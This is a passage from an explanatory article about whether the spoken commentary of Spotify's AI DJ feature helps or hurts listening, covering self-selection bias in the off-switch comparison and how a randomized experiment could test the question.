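Joe Inzerillo is the chief product and technology officer of SiriusXM, which owns Spotify's competitor Pandora. He told Michigan Public that Pandora aims to understand its listeners and its music so well that it doesn't have to explain its choices. That is why Pandora has no equivalent of DJ's voice.

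His argument is strongest for songs people already love, because they don't need persuading to listen and a remark only delays the music. It is weaker for unfamiliar songs. A recommender might correctly predict that someone will love "Harbour Road" after three listens, but that won't help if they skip it after ten seconds. A remark might persuade them to keep listening. Commentary should therefore help most with songs the listener doesn't know and least with familiar ones. Spotify could check this in its own data.

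Some evidence suggests that people value personalised song choices, whatever they think of the talk. Spotify said in 2023 that more than 81% of listeners mentioned personalisation when it asked what they liked most about the service. It was asking about Spotify as a whole and didn't ask anyone to choose between music and commentary. DJ Umami, a human DJ, told Michigan Public that she loves the DJ feature and praised how it shuffles music she likes by tempo and genre and adds a few new songs. Her quoted remarks don't mention the voice.

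The evidence that people find the talk intrusive is mostly anecdotal. Kelefa Sanneh of the New Yorker told Michigan Public that he sometimes found DJ distracting or baffling, and several reviewers welcomed the chance to turn the voice down. Reviewers and journalists aren't representative of listeners, and people content with a feature rarely write about it. No public survey or experiment seems to have measured how many DJ listeners dislike the commentary.

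Spotify's decision to add the commentary setting is slightly better evidence, because a company that believes talk increases listening has a reason not to let people turn it off. Spotify presumably expected enough people to want the option. But it suggested using the setting at dinner parties, and someone who turns the voice off for a party may still enjoy it on the way to work.

### Why people who turn off commentary are a misleading comparison

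The new setting will soon let Spotify check whether listeners who turn commentary off listen for longer than those who leave it on. That comparison could be badly wrong about how commentary affects listening time, because listeners choose the setting themselves.

Suppose DJ has 100 frequent listeners, who use it for ten hours a week, and 100 occasional listeners, who use it for two, and that commentary has no effect on how long anyone listens. Frequent listeners have heard far more of the talk and are more likely to be tired of it, so 60 of them turn it off, compared with 10 of the occasional listeners.

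| Commentary | Frequent listeners | Occasional listeners | Average listening per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 60 | 10 | 8.9 hours |
| On | 40 | 90 | 4.5 hours |

The quiet group listens for almost twice as long, but this doesn't show that commentary drives people away, because listeners chose whether to turn off the voice. That choice could also bias the comparison the other way. If those who turned off the voice were mostly people who were already losing interest in DJ, the quiet group would listen less and the talk would seem to help.

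Comparing the same person before and after they change the setting doesn't solve the problem. A host who turns off commentary for a party will probably skip fewer songs that evening because they are busy with their guests.

### A fair test

A fair test would randomize who hears the commentary. In the simplest version, DJ would choose each group of songs and write its introduction as usual, and the software would then decide at random whether to play that introduction. The songs would be the same either way, so any consistent difference in skipping would come from the talk.

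Such a test wouldn't need many people by Spotify's standards. For a yes-or-no outcome such as skipping a song, a common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is

n ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

where p is the usual rate and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. If listeners skip 30% of songs and Spotify wants to detect a change of one percentage point, it needs 16 × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 0.01², or 33,600 people in each group, with one song counted per person. This gives it about an 80% chance of noticing a real difference of that size.

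Testing one remark at a time would show whether a story makes listeners less likely to skip a song, but not whether they grow tired of the stories. For that, Spotify would have to randomly assign listeners to start with commentary on or off and follow them for several months, well past the novelty of the first week. Listeners should still be able to change the setting, but analysts would have to count them in their original group, because moving them would bring back the problem of self-selection. The measured effect would therefore be smaller than the effect on people who never change the setting.

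A third group could hear the voice give only the next song's title and artist. If this group skipped as little as the one with full commentary, the result would favour Sultan's explanation over Jernigan's. In *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs*, Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2025) used a related design for films, comparing generic explanations written by a language model with contextualised ones. They ran an online experiment with 759 people and interviewed 30 people afterwards. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out whichever result looks best. A version for DJ could compare general facts about artists with remarks about the listener's own habits.

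To judge whether the talk helps, Spotify should measure listening across the whole app, since extra time with DJ might only replace time with other playlists. It should count only the time spent on music, excluding the talk. It should also ask people whether they enjoyed the session, because someone who doesn't skip a song may be enjoying it or may have left the room.

Spotify may already have some of the data. It released the commentary setting gradually, and if it chose the first recipients at random, it could compare them with subscribers who didn't have the setting yet. That would measure the effect of offering the choice rather than the effect of the talk itself.

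The setting also makes independent research easier. A university could recruit DJ users, ask a random half to turn off commentary for two months and see who was still listening at the end. If the study had about as many participants as Feng and colleagues had, and roughly half were still using DJ at the end, it could reliably detect only differences of about ten percentage points or more. That would be enough to test whether the talk matters as much as Spotify's statements suggest.
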